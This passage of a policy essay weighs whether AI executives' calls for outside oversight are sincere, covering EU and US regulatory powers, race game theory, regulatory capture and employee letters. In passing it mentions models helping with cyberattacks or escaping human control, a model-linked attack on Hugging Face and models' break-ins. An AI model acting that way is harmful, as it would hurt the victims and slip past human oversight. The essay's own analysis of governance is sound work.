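Hassabis described three institutions in 2023, and only the weakest, a scientific panel, exists. It could still be useful, because states are unlikely to agree on thresholds or inspections while they disagree about the risks. But its yearly report is slow for a field in which the best model can become ordinary in a few months.

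### Europe's CERN for AI

The European Union has used the name "CERN for AI" for something quite different from what Hassabis had in mind. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" because scientists and companies of all sizes could use it to develop large models.

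Like CERN, a gigafactory would pool money for equipment that most users could not afford alone. But its users would build their own models and own the results, and no council of states would decide what they trained or released. The plan is meant to help Europe compete, so if it works, it could add companies to the race that Hassabis wanted a CERN-style project to slow down. A single gigafactory would have far less computing power than Colossus 2, the largest American site, even if each of its chips did the work of several H100s.

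The name is also often used for RAISE, a virtual institute that the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE brings together funding, computing power, data and researchers to help scientists develop AI and use it in their work. It could host joint safety research, which would bring it closer to the Centre for Future Generations' detailed design. Its budget is tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and it has no authority over companies.

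### Who has any of the powers?

Europe's power over AI companies comes mainly from the AI Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model if it suspects a serious risk, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. From August 2026, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

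China goes further in requiring companies to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities, and pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model would not help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

| Body | What it can do about a frontier model | Level of outside power |
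|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Test it, if the developer agrees | Inspection, while the company agrees |
| NSA and other agencies under the June order | Test its hacking skills for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Inspection, while the company agrees |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access to it | Partial veto |
| Super Intelligence Force | Agree deadlines with developers | Advice |
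| European Commission | Evaluate it, and have it restricted or withdrawn in the EU | Inspection, and a partial veto |
| Chinese authorities | Refuse to register a public service in China | Veto, for public services in China |
| UN scientific panel | Report on AI's risks in general | Advice |

Some governments have powers like those the executives requested, but each applies them to its own market or exports. No international body can inspect an AI company or block a model. OpenAI's capability limits and a slowdown under Hassabis's plan would both have to affect the decision to start training, but none of the powers in the table clearly covers that decision.

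### Did governments refuse, or did companies persuade them to?

The lack of a US AI agency in late 2026 seems due more to government refusal than to company reluctance. By July, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all asked in writing for outside tests of frontier models. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release from the first day. The administration let its plan for a regulator stall and signed an accord weaker than OpenAI's own blueprint. At the UN, it rejected a global structure while Altman and Amodei were asking for common standards.

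The companies arguably helped to shape this refusal. When Trump turned down the May draft, he said that rules could make America lose its lead over China, as OpenAI had told the White House in March 2025. Altman had made a similar argument to the Senate in May 2025. The accord also resembles the voluntary partnership that OpenAI proposed in 2025, but it lacks the proposed exemption from state laws. When the government did restrict particular models, OpenAI and Anthropic objected.

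This evidence shows agreement more clearly than influence. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, nearly two months before OpenAI's submission, so he was already sceptical of regulation. A company could also object to the summer controls and still want a regulator, since it can support safety tests but dislike an order issued without any.

The companies' influence is easier to see where governments were willing to act. OpenAI and Google tried to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act, and both opposed SB 1047 before California's governor vetoed it. Those laws could have given regulators the experience that OpenAI's 2023 plan expected countries to gain before an international agency was set up.

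Congress did not create an AI agency in 2023, even though several senators were interested in one, Altman was asking for one, and Biden was president. Some senators doubted that an agency would work. The executives also left others to work out the thresholds, inspectors and penalties, which did not make agreement easier.

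## Are the proposals sincere, self-serving or both?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept asking for outside oversight in 2026, even as the US government rejected most of it. Observers explain these requests in four ways. The executives may be afraid of what they are building but unable to slow down alone. They may want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. They may prefer a global agency that is years away to a law within months. Or they may mainly want to look responsible.

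A proposal can be both sincere and self-serving. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied an old economists' story to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In R Street's version, people who campaign for AI safety are the Baptists. The head of an AI company could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, so showing that a rule would help OpenAI or Google does not prove that Altman or Hassabis is lying about the danger.

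### Fear, and a race nobody can leave

Altman warned about AI before he had any AI products to protect. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Casey Newton recalled in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Time.

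The usual explanation for why frightened executives keep building is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made this argument, as Hassabis had at Stanford. The table uses the invented points from the earlier example of two laboratories and adds a rule that deducts 2 points from any laboratory that races. The figures are laboratory A's points.

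| What B does | A holds back | A races, no rule | A races, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The penalty turns the one point that A or B would gain by racing into a one-point loss, whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 3 points each instead of 1. A can therefore sincerely want the rule and still race until it passes.

Enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. If inspectors catch a racing laboratory only half the time, a penalty of 2 points reduces its payoff by 1 point on average. That only cancels its gain from racing, so it has no clear reason to obey. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, models regulation similarly, as a chance at each step that someone catches a developer ignoring safety.

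The dilemma also depends on how dangerous the laboratories think AI is. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two developers that share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays a cost *c* for safety, and a careless one works *s* times as fast. In one round, they get:

- **Both careful:** b/2 − c each
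- **One careless:** sb/(s + 1) for the careless developer and b/(s + 1) − c for the careful one
- **Both careless:** b/2 each

With b = 6, c = 1 and s = 2, two careful developers get 2 each and two that race carelessly get 3 each, so both would rather race and neither wants a rule. If a developer that races has a 40% chance of losing everything, it gets 2.4 on average by racing alone and 1.8 if both race. Each is then still tempted to race, although both would do better by being careful. With the same b, c and s, this dilemma exists only if the chance of disaster is between a third and a half. Below a third, both prefer racing to a rule. Above a half, each would be careful without a rule if it trusted the other to be careful too.

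Different numbers would change those limits. But an executive who says competition keeps the company in a race it would rather leave is also saying that the danger is large.

### What the race does not explain

In the example, a rule that binds every rival equally would be worth 2 points to each laboratory. A company that races only because its competitors do should want such a rule, yet OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which would have bound all the big American developers. Competitive pressure would justify their opposition only if the bill was badly designed or left out important rivals. The companies have made both arguments against regulation.

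A company can reasonably oppose a rule because it is badly designed. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a model in which punishing every risk-taker in a short race can leave society worse off, because it also discourages useful innovation. But OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 hardly criticised the bill's design, and Anthropic, a competitor, had offered to support an amended version.

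Google argued that European rules should place the strictest duties on whoever puts a general model to a risky use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, a developer builds a general system, a specialist adapts it, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule at all, because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist.

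The defence that a rule would not cover every rival is mostly about China. If A holds back while a third laboratory, C, races outside the rule, A gets 0, worse than the 1 it would get with no rule. Altman and Lehane made similar arguments in 2025, and Sacks said in August 2026 that a new agency would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

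This argument is stronger against a licence that takes months to get than against SB 1047, which required no approval before release and covered foreign companies that served Californians. Jeremy Kahn pointed out in Fortune that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He added that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

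Another, less flattering explanation, which the companies did not offer, is that a laboratory that expects to win the race may gain more from it than from a rule that holds everyone back. This differs from the example, where the two laboratories are equal. In 2024, OpenAI and Google each had some reason to expect to win.

### Would the rules shut out smaller companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes government action to suit itself. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Legislators who realise they don't understand AI ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies.

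Critics accuse the AI executives of exaggerating the danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave a few companies in control of AI and get open-source AI "regulated out of existence", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hassabis denied it and said he wanted to discuss the risks of AGI well before anything dangerous was imminent. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, since Meta was giving away its models and had a lot to lose from limits on open AI. Sacks later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reported.

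The critics' best evidence is that compliance would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need, as Axios noted, while start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

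Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Hassabis would also exempt models below the frontier. This sidesteps the accusation of regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

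Exempting start-ups below a threshold doesn't completely resolve the concern that the proposals are self-serving. An exempt start-up is not yet much of a threat to OpenAI or Google, and it loses the exemption just as its models become good enough to compete with theirs. The exemption could spare many small companies and still hinder the one or two that the incumbents worry about. A start-up just below the threshold might also hold back its next model to keep its exemption.

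But a company that gets that far can probably afford to comply. If a training run costs $1 billion, spending $20 million on compliance adds 2%. The price of computing is a much larger obstacle, and Amodei thinks it concentrates economic power anyway. Kahn compared AI with restaurants in San Francisco. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small owners do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

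Rules would harm competition more if newcomers had to wait months for approval, or if established rivals helped decide whether they got it. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would exclude open models, however much their developers spent on compliance.

On open models, the companies' behaviour has not matched LeCun's prediction very well. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Signing required little of them, and both companies could still back a rule that open developers cannot meet. Even so, it would be odd for a company that wanted to outlaw open models to sign the letter.

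Capture can also mean that companies get weak rules, or none. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly about this and about rules that favour some policy goals too heavily. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what governments discuss. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* searched 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international summits, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The count measures how often the articles described such influence, not how often it changed a law.

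If OpenAI and Google planned to bury smaller rivals in regulation, they passed up several opportunities by lobbying against binding rules until 2025.

### Asking for a distant agency instead of a near law

A company that wanted to delay regulation could propose a global agency, which might take a decade to set up, and point to that proposal whenever a legislature was about to act. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar charge in April 2026. He agreed with Altman that democratic processes should govern AI, but wrote that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn" when they tried to govern it. He also criticised an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. It would have shielded developers from liability for serious harm if they had not caused it recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

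Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, had a similar complaint about a 13-page OpenAI paper from the same month, which suggested public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and other ways to prepare for superintelligence. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He argued that such big changes happen only if somebody fights for them, and suggested that the AI industry spend its political money on doing so.

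OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the delay explanation fairly well. It proposed an international authority in 2023 without giving a date, preferred regulation by Congress to regulation by California in 2024, and wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government in 2025. The 2026 plans fit less well, because Hassabis wanted his Standards Body to start work within months and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules by December.

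Five state legislators, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, set the companies a useful test on 3 September 2026. They had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to immediately negotiate a shared framework for pacing development that independent third parties could verify. The legislators did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments.

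The world's lack of readiness for a treaty would not justify refusing this request, although antitrust law might be a real obstacle. OpenAI's capability limits in November met part of it but left out independent verification, the part that would reduce the laboratories' control.

### Good publicity

OpenAI released its 13-page paper on 6 April, the same day that The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) connected the paper with growing competition and OpenAI's expected stock market listing, and thought it presented the company as a responsible guide to superintelligence. The New Republic doubted that OpenAI meant the proposals to become law and saw them as daring Democrats to stand in the way of progress.

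The paper's release date is weak evidence of insincerity. OpenAI presumably knew that the article was coming, but it could have planned the release long before. The paper's vagueness is better evidence, because a company that only wants to look responsible doesn't need to work out who would enforce its ideas. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman that she had heard most of the paper's ideas at Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. She thought the ideas were fine but lacked any mechanism to carry them out.

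If the executives' warnings are advertising, they have had some bad side effects. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for making the public dislike AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was a "crisis of trust" and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Asking for regulation is safer publicity than predicting disaster, because it makes a company look powerful and responsible and requires nothing of the company until lawmakers act.

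Reputation does not explain everything the companies have asked for, such as OpenAI's proposed duty to notify the victims of its models' break-ins.

### What people inside the companies say

Employees have less reason than a chief executive to improve the company's image. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to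 deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, with help from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the key signatories Mowshowitz named. By one count that evening, the signatories were about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter does not show whether the other employees agree with it.

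It is still good evidence that many people who build these models are sincerely worried. The copied list includes 267 anonymous signatories, who could not have been seeking public credit. Many signatories probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. Some of their comments went further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". His colleague Geoff Penington, who also raised the antitrust problem, said he now rather wished that big improvements in training were harder to find.

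The letter is weaker evidence of the companies' motives. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it, so it was not a protest against management. Supporting research into ways to slow or stop AI development later also requires no sacrifice from a company now. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording as necessary to get so many signatures.

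Thirteen current and former employees, mostly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an earlier letter in 2024 asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. They wrote that without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. A company that asks for outside scrutiny while its contracts keep staff quiet is less credible, even if its leaders are sincere.

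Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half investigating Altman for The New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a technology this important. In introducing her interview with the two reporters, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), Kate Klonick noted that the article also covered how Altman presents OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders.

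Sutskever and Amodei now run competing companies, but they compiled their material while working at OpenAI, so rivalry between companies is not a reason to dismiss it. These are still allegations, and a person who misleads colleagues can also be truly afraid of AI. The allegations matter here mainly as a reason to discount any promise by Altman that nobody can enforce, such as a promise to pause or to share models for testing, and this strengthens the case for an outside regulator. Altman himself wrote a few days later that the democratic process had to remain "more powerful than companies".

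### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All four explanations predict that executives will give speeches supporting oversight, so more speeches will not settle the question. The explanations differ on what a company will do when lawmakers consider a specific law.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Fear and a race | The company backs a specific, enforceable bill that binds its rivals too, and keeps backing it when the bill threatens one of its own products |
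| Shutting out rivals | It lobbies for lower thresholds that catch smaller companies, or for a say in approving newcomers' models |
| Delay | Whenever a law comes close to passing, it prefers a different law that is further away |
| Reputation | Its proposals follow bad news, and it puts no draft law or lobbying money behind them |

The timing of support also matters, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill that is certain to pass. OpenAI endorsed its four California bills only after the legislature had passed them. Amodei took a bigger risk in June 2026 when he asked for an agency with immediate power to block models, even though the administration was hostile to the idea and his own company's models would be among the first the agency examined. Sacks would answer that Anthropic expects to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

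Political spending is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, because it is harder to fake. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Goldman that OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reports were good, and that he hoped the company would stop attacking politicians who proposed the same things. He was referring to the campaign against Bores by Leading the Future, a fund whose largest donor was Brockman. Goldman reported that people also consider Lehane a force behind the fund, which would tie it more closely to OpenAI than Brockman's donations do. If the fund started supporting candidates who wanted compulsory audits, that would be some evidence that the proposals are sincere.

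A bill giving CAISSI 60 days to evaluate each frontier model and the power to block its release would be a harder test of the companies' sincerity, especially if Congress voted on it a month before OpenAI or Google planned to launch a flagship model. A company that mainly feared losing the race should support the bill, as long as its competitors had to wait too. It might reasonably ask for a firm deadline and for the same rule to cover Chinese models sold in America. If it got both and still opposed the bill, fear of losing the race would no longer be a convincing reason.
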